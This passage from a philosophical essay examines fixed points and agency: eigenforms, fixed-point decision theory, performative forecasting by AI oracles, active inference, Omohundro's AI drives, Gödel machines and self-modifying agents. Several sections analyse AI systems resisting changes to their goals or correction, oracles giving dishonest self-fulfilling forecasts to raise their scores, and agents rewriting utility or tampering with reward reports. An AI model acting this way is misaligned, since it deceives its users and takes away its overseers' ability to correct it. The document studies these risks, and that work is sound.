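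Louis Kauffman, in *Reflexivity and Eigenform* (2009), builds on this idea and calls the fixed point an eigenform. If O is an observer's way of acting on what it perceives, an object is any A that satisfies O(A) = A. A brick wall is solid for a person because every push meets the same resistance. A neutrino passes through it, so Kauffman says the wall is not an eigenform for the neutrino. Whether something counts as an object therefore depends partly on the observer.

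The same reasoning can apply to the observer. In his *EigenForm* slides, Kauffman quotes von Foerster's formula: "I am the observed link between myself and observing myself." On this account, the "I" is whatever stays constant when an observer observes itself, and it doesn't require a separate thing behind the observing.

Kauffman has two arguments that eigenforms exist. The first applies a transformation F endlessly, giving J = F(F(F(...))). One more application changes nothing, so F(J) = J. If F draws a box around whatever it receives, J is an infinite nest of boxes. Kauffman admits that nobody can make such a nest, only imagine it. In the conference abstract *Eigenform*, he calls it "enlightening and frustrating" that every recursion has a fixed point at this level of abstraction. He adds in *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) that the fixed point may belong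 to a newly created domain, outside the one in which the transformation began. This makes the result of little use for actual systems. If a robot adds one to its estimate of its own size at every update, infinity is a fixed point of the rule, but the robot never reaches it.

A more demanding definition of self-reference does not necessarily avoid this problem. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites Hofstadter, excludes mere repetition by requiring the transformation to preserve the relations among a system's states, at least approximately. A quarter turn of a wheel meets this requirement because it preserves every distance on the wheel, and it also leaves the hub in place, yet a wheel does not refer to anything.

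Kauffman's second argument uses reflexive domains and needs no infinite process. A set D is a reflexive domain if its elements correspond one-to-one to the maps in [D, D], a chosen collection of maps from D to itself. Each element therefore also acts as a transformation of D. Write ax for the result of applying a to x. Every F in the collection then has a fixed point. To prove this, let G(x) = F(xx) and let g be the element that acts as G. Then gg = G(g) = F(gg), so gg is a fixed point of F. Kauffman calls G "F's Gremlin" because it seems harmless until someone applies it to itself. He notes that the proof is Lawvere's, adapted to a single domain.

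### Whether anything real is a reflexive domain

The proof assumes that G is in the chosen collection. As with Lawvere's theorem for plain sets, the collection can contain every map only if D has just one element. For a larger domain to satisfy the theorem, its collection must leave out every map without a fixed point. The mathematician Dana Scott constructed such domains for the theory of programming languages, and their collections contain only maps that are continuous in a special sense.

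Negation has no fixed point among the two truth values, because neither solves x = not-x. Kauffman compares the resulting oscillation between true and false to the buzzer of a doorbell. To give negation a fixed point, one has to add a third value that it leaves unchanged. According to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Varela constructed a three-valued calculus and described the third value, which arises from self-reference, as an "autonomous" state. The calculus contains nothing that acts, although the name suggests a link with agency.

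Some very simple objects are reflexive domains in a restricted sense, and if that were enough for a self, they would have selves. Kauffman gives the example of a set with three elements, a, b and c, which describes a way of colouring the arcs of a trefoil knot with three colours. Each element combined with itself gives itself, and any two different elements give the third. Combining with a therefore leaves a unchanged and swaps b with c. Each element is both an object and an action on the whole set, and each is a fixed point of its own action.

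Actual machines fall well short of the unrestricted condition, in which elements stand for every map. A machine with n possible states has n^n maps from states to states, and its states can stand for at most n of them. For ten states, that is ten maps out of ten billion. Kauffman mentions people, companies and markets as possible examples of reflexive domains, since a published theory of a market becomes part of what its traders think about. But a market would be a reflexive domain only if its participants corresponded one to one with the permitted changes in the market. Kauffman says that a reflexive domain is "not an already-existing structure" but one that grows as its members define new processes, and that his paper does not yet deal with actual persons. In *A concise approach to eigenform and reflexivity*, Kauffman (2017) says that people produce eigenform models of themselves, but that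 nobody is identical with their models. If so, the fixed point is at most a person's model of the self.

### A self-model that no longer changes

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach promotes the machine consciousness hypothesis, which holds that any computational system can be conscious if it perceives that it is perceiving. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Stephen Fitz proposes to study how self-models could emerge in a simulation. The simulation's lower layer is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. Above it, many small neural networks each predict one region of the grid and send each other messages. The messages are too short to carry all of the sender's information, so each network has to model how the others represent the world. Fitz expects this mutual modelling to settle into a shared description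 of the whole group.

Fitz expresses the result as a fixed point. Let M be the system's internal model, and let D(M) be a description of the system that includes its own modelling. A stable self-model is an M* with D(M*) ≅ M*, where ≅ means "has the same structure as", so describing the system again would add nothing new. Fitz does not prove that such an M* exists, or show that D meets the conditions of Brouwer's or Banach's theorem. The equation also does not ensure that the self-model contains anything. If all the networks always sent the same message, their shared description could be stable but empty. Fitz avoids this by having the networks adjust their codes to convey as much information as the limit on message length allows. The content of the self-model therefore depends on a training objective that the experimenter chose.

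Fitz reports no experiments. Even if his proposal succeeded, the version he specifies most fully would not produce an agent. The grid follows its own rule whatever the networks predict, so the networks can revise their models and messages but cannot change the grid. A later sketch adds variables through which a system's internal states could affect its surroundings. Fitz also gives the self a limited role in making decisions, describing it as "more like a narrator than a commander", a useful fiction that helps a complex system regulate itself.

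### Self-production and goals

Maturana and Varela based their account on living cells. They called a system autopoietic, or self-producing, if it is a network of processes whose products regenerate the network and mark it off from its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane that keeps them together. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes their claim that physical autopoiesis is necessary and sufficient for life.

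Varela then generalised the idea to organizational closure, in which a system's processes depend on and sustain one another, whether or not they produce molecules. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* reports his Closure Thesis as the claim that every autonomous system is organizationally closed and that eigenbehaviour constitutes its identity. But the argument from self-reference depends on the converse, that every organizationally closed system is autonomous. The thesis also concerns how a system keeps its identity, which is a weaker property than having goals of its own.

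Self-production is also different from self-description. The heat of a candle flame melts wax, which rises up the wick and keeps the flame burning, but the flame contains no description of itself. A cell contains a partial description of itself, since its genome specifies its proteins much as von Neumann's blueprint specifies the parts of his machine. But the cell's enzymes and membrane sustain each other through cause and effect, and this would keep the cell going whether or not anything in it represented the cell as a whole.

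There is a good case that a cell has a goal and does not merely persist. In the Game of Life, a pattern of five filled squares called a glider reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. It persists, but one stray filled square in its path can destroy it. A living cell can repair a torn membrane. When the bacterium *E. coli* runs out of glucose but has lactose available, it produces the enzymes it needs to digest lactose. It pursues the same end by different means, and no designer gave it that end.

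The mechanism behind the switch weakens the case. A protein normally blocks the genes for digesting lactose, and a product of lactose removes the block. IPTG, a chemical the bacterium cannot digest, also removes it, and the bacterium then wastes energy making the enzymes. Its response depends on which molecules are present, not on any estimate of what the enzymes will achieve, so it is not agency in the sense of action that depends on expected results. Natural selection explains why the response usually helps. Cells also do not always work for their own survival, since many cells in animal bodies dismantle themselves when they receive certain signals.

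In this respect the bacterium resembles a thermostat whose set points come from evolution. A defender of the cybernetic view can reply that a thermostat regulates a room, while a cell regulates the processes that keep it alive, and that this makes survival the cell's own goal. This is a serious argument, but it derives the goal from self-maintenance, so it would apply equally to a cell with no model of itself.

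## The view that agency is choice among self-fulfilling beliefs

Beliefs can form loops, as symbols, perception and chemistry can. Suppose a placebo cures all patients who expect to recover, even those who know it is a placebo, and no others. A patient will then be right whether she expects to recover or to stay ill. Since she can't choose between these expectations on accuracy, she may as well adopt the one that makes her well. Decision theorists who treat agency as choice among self-fulfilling beliefs think that action in general works this way.

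Economists worked out the mathematics first. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces it to 1954, when Herbert Simon, and Emile Grunberg with Franco Modigliani, replied to critics who thought people's reactions would always make a public forecast wrong. They used Brouwer's theorem to show that a correct public forecast can exist. For example, if publishing a poll shifts votes by an amount that varies continuously with the published figure, at least one figure will match the resulting vote.

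### Fixed points as options

Fixed-point decision theory, or FixDT, turns this into a decision rule. Abram Demski, who set it out, credits the ideas mainly to Scott Garrabrant, who also named the theory, and then to Sam Eisenstat, himself and several others.

Standard decision theory gives an agent a probability distribution and a list of actions. FixDT starts instead with a function b from probability distributions to probability distributions. If p is a distribution the agent might adopt, b(p) describes what the agent thinks would happen if it adopted p. For the weather, b is constant, because rain does not depend on anyone's forecast. For the placebo it is not. The theory then imposes two constraints. The epistemic constraint is that the agent must settle on a p with b(p) = p, so that its beliefs do not refute themselves. The instrumental constraint is that, among these fixed points, it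 must settle on one with the highest expected utility:

maximise E_p(U) over all p such that b(p) = p.

Demski requires b to be continuous so that a fixed point exists. This requirement matters for a sentence X asserting that the agent's probability for X is below 1/2. Without it, b would jump from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and have no fixed point, like the function without one in the discussion of Brouwer's theorem. A continuous b must replace the jump with a steep slope, which has a fixed point near 1/2. Demski interprets the slope as a limit on how precisely the agent knows its own beliefs.

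One objection to the epistemic constraint is that it rules out false beliefs that would lead to better results. The usual reply is that an agent which adopts p because it expects b(p) to follow already believes b(p), so the result is b(b(p)). For example, a climber might tell herself that she is certain to make a jump, because certainty would raise her chance to 80%. She really believes that her chance is 80%, and her body responds to that belief. This reply assumes that an agent cannot hide its reasons from itself, which is more plausible for an ideal reasoner than for a person.

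FixDT treats an actuator as a part of the world that responds to the agent's probabilities, so it has no separate category for actions. Suppose a robot's arm makes each movement with exactly the probability the robot assigns to it. Every distribution over arm movements is then a fixed point, and picking the best one gives the same result as the ordinary rule of picking the best action. This offers an answer to the puzzle of what it means for Emmy to choose one action over the others when she takes only one. Her options are the beliefs that would come true if she held them, and several can be available at once even though she will hold only one.

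*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict everything in their universe, including themselves. It defines an agent's self-model as the probability the agent assigns to its own next action, given all that it has done and observed so far. In FixDT the actuators respond to this prediction, so a different prediction would produce a different action, whereas an ordinary prediction of this kind only describes what the agent will do.

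The beliefs have to be probabilities for this to work, because if believing meant proving, Löb's theorem could lead to a contradiction. Suppose a robot raises its arm if it proves that the arm will go up, and lowers it if it proves that the arm will go down. If the robot can prove that it follows both rules, then by Löb's theorem it proves both that the arm will go up and that it will go down. A consistent robot therefore cannot prove that it follows both rules. *On decision-prediction fixed points* raises a similar worry about contradictory beliefs, and suggests that an agent whose beliefs approach certainty only gradually can choose among them before it becomes certain.

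### A motor that responds to belief

Suppose a robot has a motor that it cannot switch on directly. If p is the robot's probability that the motor will run, the motor runs with probability

b(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The fixed points solve 3p² − 2p³ = p, which rearranges to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so they are 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope of b is 6p − 6p², which is 0 at p = 0 and p = 1, and 3/2 at p = 1/2. A fixed point is attracting if the slope there is smaller than 1 in size and repelling if it is larger, so 0 and 1 are attracting and 1/2 is repelling. Applying b repeatedly from 0.6 gives roughly 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.998, approaching 1. Starting from 0.4, the values fall towards 0 in the same way.

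If the robot's utility function assigns 1 to the motor running and 0 to its staying off, expected utility equals p, and FixDT selects p = 1. The robot believes that the motor will run, and it does. If the designer reverses the utilities, expected utility equals 1 − p, and FixDT selects p = 0.

| Fixed point | Slope of b | Nearby beliefs | Expected utility if running is worth 1 | Expected utility if staying off is worth 1 |
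|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Move towards it | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3/2 | Move away from it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | Move towards it | 1 | 0 |

The function b, which contains everything the robot knows about how its beliefs affect the motor, is the same whichever goal the robot has. If the robot values both outcomes equally, the instrumental constraint does not select between them, even though the robot's self-knowledge is as good as before. FixDT therefore explains how a system with preferences can act through its beliefs, but not where the preferences come from, unless utility is itself defined by which states are stable, as one proposal holds.

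Repeatedly applying b is also different from choosing. From 0.6, the values approach 1 whatever the robot's utility function, so a robot that only kept correcting its forecast would start its motor even if running were the worse outcome. FixDT needs a procedure that finds the fixed points and compares them, and it needs more than one fixed point. If b were a contraction, Banach's theorem would guarantee exactly one. The reconstructed argument requires a self-model that the system is sure to settle into, but the contraction condition that would guarantee this would also leave the system with no alternatives to choose between.

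A related doubt is whether accurate self-prediction amounts to deciding at all. *On decision-prediction fixed points* suggests that an agent that models its own thoughts well enough is thereby deciding. A commenter replies that people can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. For example, a man might correctly predict that he will stay in bed all morning. FixDT distinguishes two cases. If he would stay in bed whatever he believed, then b is constant, and he can forecast his staying there but not choose it. If believing that he would get up would get him up, he has another fixed point available and has failed to use it. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes every case of weak will either a lack of control or a failure to find the better belief. It leaves out the person who knows of the better belief and still does not adopt it.

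### Learning what one controls

So far the robot has known b, but Demski is pessimistic about whether a FixDT agent could learn it. Suppose the agent uses a weighted average of several hypotheses about b. It observes only whether the motor ran, not the probability that it would. The natural way to learn is to give more weight to the hypotheses that raised the probability of what then happened, and less to those that lowered it.

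Demski describes a false hypothesis that this method cannot correct. Under this hypothesis, the true probability is always halfway between the agent's belief and the bad fixed point. If running is the better outcome in the motor example, the bad fixed point is 0 and the false hypothesis is h(p) = p/2. If h has more than a fifth of the weight and the true b has the rest, their weighted average has only one fixed point, at 0. The robot then has to believe that the motor will stay off, and the motor does stay off. Both hypotheses predict exactly that at p = 0, so neither gains or loses weight. The robot may never find out that it could have run its motor.

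The robot can learn if h has less weight. If h has a tenth of the weight, the average has a fixed point at about 0.94, which the robot selects. There, b predicts a 0.99 probability that the motor will run, and h predicts 0.47. The motor usually runs, so b gains weight and the robot's belief moves closer to 1. This depends on 1 being an attracting fixed point. Near a repelling fixed point, the actual probability is further from that point than the robot's belief is, so evidence counts against the hypotheses that pull the belief towards it. Demski concludes that an agent may be able to learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones, even though the repelling ones might be much better. With different wiring, 1/2 would be attracting and 0 and 1 repelling, so the robot could learn to leave its motor to chance but not to control it.

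One reply is that this happens to every learner. Someone who never tries oysters may never find out that she likes them. Demski accepts the comparison, but experiments are harder for a FixDT agent. A diner can order oysters while expecting to dislike them, whereas a FixDT agent can try out a belief only if it already regards the belief as a fixed point, because otherwise it would violate the epistemic constraint. So a system may not come to control everything it could, even if it has clear preferences and its beliefs affect the world.

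### Forecasters that influence what they forecast

The robot's preferences came from an explicit utility function. A forecaster scored only on accuracy seems to have no other preferences, which is one reason for proposals to build AI "oracles" that only answer questions. The rule used to score forecasts is proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the highest expected score by reporting its true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The quadratic rule, which is strictly proper, gives a score of 1 − (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

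When the report does affect the outcome, a proper scoring rule can reward a dishonest report more than an honest one. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) write f(p) for the probability of the event after the forecaster has reported p, and count a report as honest if f(p) = p. Suppose f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p. The only honest report is 0.6, with an expected quadratic score of 0.760. A report of 0.8 raises the probability of the event to 0.68 and the expected score to 0.768, the highest available. The report is wrong by 12 percentage points, but an event with probability 0.68 is easier to predict than one with probability 0.6, and this raises the expected score by more than the error lowers it.

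Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has cases like this, even when f has a unique fixed point. If f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report almost never coincides with a fixed point, except possibly at the extremes. If there are two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, designers can choose a rule whose best reports are as close to honest as they like. But such a rule penalizes errors at some probabilities exponentially more than the same errors at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule achieves this. The researchers also simulated 948 randomly generated linear response functions with five outcomes. Under the quadratic rule, the best report was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. This is a toy setting, but it suggests that the effect is not confined to specially constructed cases.

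*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an earlier post on the same research, concludes that such oracles "essentially act like agents". It compares them with a trader who holds securities that pay out if a candidate wins, and who may buy more at a loss if this makes the candidate more likely to win. The comparison is apt because the oracle selects reports partly for their effects and ranks those effects by score.

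But the ranking comes from the scoring rule. In one of Oesterheld and colleagues' examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic rule, the forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected score. If the rule also awards one point when a run happens, it is still proper, because the bonus doesn't change which forecast is best for a forecaster that cannot affect the outcome. But 90% becomes the best honest forecast, with an expected score of 1.81 against 1.01 for 10%. If the point is awarded when there is no run, the two scores are swapped. As with the robot's motor, the same self-fulfilling forecasts can serve opposite goals, but here the designer might choose a goal without noticing.

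A forecaster can also settle on a self-fulfilling prediction without ranking outcomes. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, considers systems that adjust their forecast to match the current probability as if the forecast did not affect it. A "stop-gradient" makes machine-learning software ignore a chosen path of influence during training, here the path from the forecast to the event. Starting from a report of 0.8 in the earlier example, such a system moves to 0.68, then 0.632, then 0.613, and approaches the honest answer of 0.6. In the bank example, a first forecast of 50% leads to 10%, and one of 70% leads to 90%. Whether the bank survives depends on the first forecast, and the system never compares the two outcomes.

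Treutlein and Hudson think that training on historical data could produce this kind of system, because no forecast can change the past. Such a system might model its own influence on the world correctly and still have no preference about how to use it. They add that the incentive can return if developers test several learning methods and keep the one with the best total score, because this selection favours methods that make events easier to predict.

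Heitzig regards selecting one self-consistent forecast over another as an act, whatever the reason for it, and proposes to take the selection away from the oracle. In his example, a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true, because investors read the answer. Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities built by a fixed rule. In one case, the company's chance is 0.2 with no forecast, and announcing 0.2, 0.1 or both leads to 0.1. The rule starts with 0.2, adds 0.1 because announcing 0.2 produces it, and stops because nothing new appears. The resulting answer, {0.1, 0.2}, omits 0.9, which would also have come true and which the founder would have much preferred. Heitzig therefore offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling number. In both versions, Heitzig settles the choice in advance by selecting the rule,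 and the oracle only applies it.

### Language models in a closed loop

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that prediction alone could give a language model both greater self-awareness and a drive to change the world. They start from the fact that a model trained to predict text also affects the world that produces text. People publish its output, carry out plans it suggests, feed its answers into other software and pick up ideas from it. They wrote that in 2023 these effects mostly did not feed back into the model, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and little of the training data came from the model's own activity.

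They expected this gap to close in three ways. A model's published output could end up in its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune later versions on conversations with users, or a model could learn continuously from users' responses. Prediction error could then fall either because the model changes to fit the text or because the text changes to fit the model. For instance, a model might explain a formula in a way that people find helpful and repeat in papers and blogs. Training the next model on that explanation would reinforce whatever had produced it.

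The argument for self-awareness uses a thought experiment in which someone sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and has to work out which person on screen is herself. Knowing her hair colour would help, but waving a hand would be much quicker. By analogy, a model that can observe the results of its own outputs should be able to locate itself in the world more easily. Kulveit and colleagues add that successive models must be similar enough to identify with one another, a condition that single organisms meet automatically.

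Daniel Filan, interviewing Kulveit in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, pointed out that the viewer could find herself without acting, by looking for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit agreed that other methods exist but considered them slower and less reliable. If so, action helps a system find itself but is not strictly necessary. Filan also asked why the loop is not already closed, since a language model produces a word and then reads it as part of its input. Kulveit accepted that this closes the loop for the length of a conversation, but compared it to short-term memory. The conversation does not normally change the model's weights, and most of the model's picture of the world comes from training on text it did not affect.

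Kulveit mentioned in support of his view that models from companies other than OpenAI often identified themselves as ChatGPT, apparently because so much text on the internet is about it. This suggests that models pick up a self-description from their training data. But the description was wrong, and a model could produce it just by learning what chatbots usually say, so it is weak evidence of self-awareness.

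The case for a drive to act depends on how the model's output feeds back into its training. Training that treats the collected text as given is close to Treutlein and Hudson's stop-gradient case. The model and the world's text can influence each other until they match, and they might settle on almost any stable pattern, such as a phrase that becomes common because models use it. Nothing in this process needs to compare one pattern with another. If developers also keep whichever models best predict later text, they favour models whose output makes later text more predictable, and something closer to a drive could develop. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results of its actions, would also create pressure towards certain outcomes, but there the developers choose what to reward.

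### Preferences as prior beliefs

Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour that Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the error, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it true. If I predict that I will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds, my sensory input doesn't match the prediction at first, and I remove the mismatch by picking up the cup. Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists find it fairly uncontroversial that the brain predicts its sensory input, but that it is more disputed whether the same machinery guides action.

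The general version is the free energy principle, which Friston and others extend to all living things. An observation o is surprising to the extent that the system's model gives it a low probability, and the measure of surprise is −ln p(o). Calculating this exactly is often too hard, so the theory uses a quantity that is never smaller, the variational free energy:

F = −ln p(o) + D.

Here D is zero if the system has drawn exactly the right conclusions about the causes of o, and positive otherwise. Perception reduces F by reducing D. Action reduces F by producing observations that already have a high probability under the model.

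This produces useful behaviour only if the model gives high probability to the right things. Kulveit describes the standard solution as "fixed priors", which are expectations that experience does not revise. On his account, evolution has fixed the expectation that body temperature will be normal. A person who gets cold therefore has a prediction error that remains until she warms up, rather than learning to expect the cold. Over time she also learns other expectations, such as that she will wear a jacket outside in winter. If the fixed prior gives normal temperature a probability of 0.95 and cold a probability of 0.05, their surprise values are about 0.05 and 3.0, so the system works to stay warm. If the two probabilities were swapped, the same equations would make it seek the cold.

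This fixed prior has the same function as the utilities in the motor example. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, make this explicit in *Active Inference* (2026). In their models, an agent's preferences are the logarithms of prior probabilities over observations and are separate from its beliefs about the current state of the world, so it can believe that it is cold and prefer to be warm. They propose measuring agency by empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent can vary what it expects to observe by varying its actions. Because empowerment depends only on how actions lead to observations, reversing the agent's preferences would not change it.

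Filan asked Kulveit whether prediction can cover both belief and desire, since we should revise a belief that doesn't match the world but change the world when it doesn't match a desire. If the aim is only to see a hand holding a cup, looking at a picture of one would do. Kulveit answered that the difference lies at the edge of the body, where muscles can move to match a prediction but light-sensitive cells in the eye cannot. He also expects belief and desire to blur in practice, making people prone to wishful thinking. His answer explains how one mechanism could serve both purposes, but it still requires some predictions to resist revision while others change.

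A well-known objection shows how much depends on those predictions. If organisms try to minimise surprise, why do they not find a dark, silent room and stay there? Nothing unexpected would happen. Supporters reply that the room would surprise an animal that expects to be fed, since it would soon be hungry, and hunger has low probability under its fixed priors. They also point out that when an agent plans ahead, it minimises expected free energy, which rewards gaining information as well as reaching preferred observations:

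expected free energy = expected surprise relative to preferences − expected gain in information.

Wilson and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which one arm leads to cheese and the other to a shock. If both arms are equally likely to hold the cheese, an agent that goes straight to one has an even chance of a shock. It can first consult a cue that tells it which arm to take, and the expected gain in information counts in favour of doing so. A dark room offers no such gain once the agent has explored it.

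The two replies solve different problems. An interest in information explains why an agent would leave a room it already knows, but not why it should prefer cheese to a shock. It also gives an agent that has learned everything it can about its surroundings no reason to choose one place over another. Kulveit concedes much of this, saying that without something to encode preferences, an active inference system would explore a little and then try to make its environment more predictable. Fixed priors do get the animal out of the room to look for food, because evolution has made hunger improbable in its model. But an animal whose priors favoured darkness and an empty stomach could minimise free energy just as well by staying there until it starved.

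## The view that self-modification makes existing goals stable

In active inference, evolution fixes an animal's basic goals as expectations that experience does not revise. A program that can rewrite the code for its own goal lacks this protection. Researchers who work on self-modifying AI have mostly argued that such a program would still keep its goal, because it would use its current goal to judge any change.

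### Omohundro's drives

The best-known version of this argument comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), who describes several "drives" that he expects in advanced AI systems unless their designers counteract them. He argues that a system that already pursues a goal will tend to model its own operation and improve itself, because a better system achieves more of the goal. His argument therefore goes from having a goal to modelling oneself, the reverse of the reconstructed argument.

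Omohundro also expects a self-improving system to make its goals precise. His example, from *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) on his website Self-Aware Systems, is a chess program that should also play draughts. Before each move, the program has to decide how much each game matters. A utility function settles such conflicts. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) claims that self-improvement makes systems converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on microeconomics.

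A system with inconsistent preferences can waste resources by its own standards. Suppose a program prefers chess to draughts, draughts to go, and go to chess, and uses some of its limited computing time whenever it switches to a game it prefers. After three switches, it is playing the original game with less computing time left. This gives it a reason to remove the cycle from its preferences, but only if it values computing time. The argument applies to systems that already have preferences and doesn't show that a system without them would acquire any.

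The claim that a system will act as if it maximised a utility function has content only if utility depends on something other than the system's own actions, such as games won. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) point out in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that any policy, meaning any rule for selecting actions, maximises the utility function that awards 1 for following the policy and 0 for departing from it, so even a thermostat counts as a maximiser.

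Omohundro expects a system with a utility function to resist changes to that function. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot opposes having draughts added to its goals because it would then play less chess. But a very poor system might accept payment for adopting the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Even then, the system judges the bargain by its current goals. Omohundro considers such situations rare and artificial, but they might be common among systems that compete for resources, so the argument establishes at most a tendency to preserve goals.

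### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that changes itself only after proving that the change serves its goal. It works as follows.

1. The initial software has two parts. A problem solver, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, acts in the world. A proof searcher looks for ways to improve the software.
2. The designer supplies a utility function. Typically this is the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life, where a reward is a number that the machine receives as input.
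3. The designer also supplies axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the rewards, the utility function and the initial software, including the proof searcher itself. As with a quine, this self-description does not lead to a regress.
4. The proof searcher generates pairs, each consisting of a program that would rewrite the software and an attempted proof that the rewrite is worth making. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so every line follows from the axioms.
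5. The proof must end in a "target theorem", which states that running the rewriting program now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the program, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching for better rewrites. Suppose the present problem solver would earn 80 on its own and a candidate rewrite would raise this to 100, but the machine could expect 105 if it kept searching and adopted a better rewrite later. If its axioms are true, the machine cannot prove the target theorem for this candidate, because 100 is less than 105. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite it makes globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial method of searching for proofs.

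The machine's goal comes from the axioms. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds 3 to the total reward whenever two particular input bits are both 1. The proof searcher can derive consequences from this axiom, but it did not select it. A later overview of AI, *2006* (2007), describes the goal as "an arbitrary user-defined utility function". The machine could in principle rewrite even this function, but only after proving that the rewrite is "useful according to the present utility function", a phrase of Schmidhuber's quoted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011).

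Because it requires proof, the machine must also ignore every improvement that it cannot prove useful. For some environments and utility functions it can never prove a target theorem, so it keeps its original software and goal, however much it might gain by changing. Working systems drop the proof requirement. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and select changes by scores on programming benchmarks.

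### When a change of goal looks attractive

Everitt and colleagues looked for conditions under which the argument for goal protection fails. In one of their models, an agent takes an ordinary action at each step and selects the utility function it will use from the next step on. In a second model, it selects its next policy directly, by name. Each policy is a rule for selecting actions and further policies, and by Cantor's argument there are more such rules than actions, so some policies must lack names and be unavailable to the agent.

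An agent in these models values an option by adding up the scores of all future steps, with later steps counting for less:

value = x₀ + γx₁ + γ²x₂ + …

Here x₀ is the score of the present step, x₁ is the expected score of the next step, and so on. γ is a number between 0 and 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of calculating the scores. A hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores every step with its present utility function, but predicts its behaviour as if modifications had no effect on it. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how modifications would change its behaviour.

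In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and careful play earns an average of 0.6 per move, but after the change the agent would play carelessly and earn 0.1. The agent can now keep its goal or change it, and it makes the same good move either way.

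Since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, keeping the goal is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 for all three agents. The value of changing it depends on the agent. The hedonistic agent counts 1 for every move, which gives 10. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing carefully, which gives 6. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the present move and 0.1 for each later one, which gives 0.6 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.5.

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Behaviour it predicts after a change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
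|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at each step | Makes no difference here | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | Careful play | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | Careless play | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, the ignorant agent might do either, and the realistic agent keeps it. A change always yields 1.5 when measured by the original goal, whatever the agent expected.

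Everitt and colleagues prove these results in general. No policy has a higher hedonistic value than one that sets utility to 1 forever. The ignorant agent may damage itself by accident, because self-modification never affects the value it assigns to an option. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy adopts only policies that also act optimally by the original utility function in every situation it reaches. Suppose a possible successor would act worse than the present policy after some input. Because the agent gives every possible input a positive probability, the successor has lower expected utility than the present policy, and the agent does not select it. The same reasoning applies to each later choice.

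*Model-based Utility Functions* reached a similar conclusion earlier for an agent that modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value. Everitt and colleagues drop that restriction, so their agent may also make changes that leave its value the same, such as a rewrite that speeds up its calculations. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifications and evaluates the future with its current utility function.

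A self-model is therefore necessary for this kind of stability, and the ignorant agent is at risk because it lacks one. But a self-model is not sufficient, because the hedonistic agent would still set its utility to 1 even if it predicted its later behaviour perfectly. With equally good self-models, the hedonistic and realistic agents treat their goals in opposite ways because their designers wrote different value functions.

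The theorem is also a limited guide to real systems. It assumes that the agent knows what every modification would do, but a real system would have to learn this. It covers changes to the utility function but not to the function's inputs, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. Stability can also be unwelcome, because an agent given the wrong goal will resist correction, and one meant to refine its goal by learning may remove the learning process.

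### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can calculate the expected utility of any successor, but an agent that relies on proofs, as a Gödel machine does, may be unable to justify a successor, even one with exactly the same goal.

Suppose a robot, Alpha, reasons in a consistent theory T that contains Peano arithmetic, and takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe. It could build Beta, which has a faster processor and follows the same rule. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, discuss the general problem of reasoning reliably about future versions that may be much more intelligent than the present one. Alpha cannot predict each of Beta's actions, so it needs a general argument:

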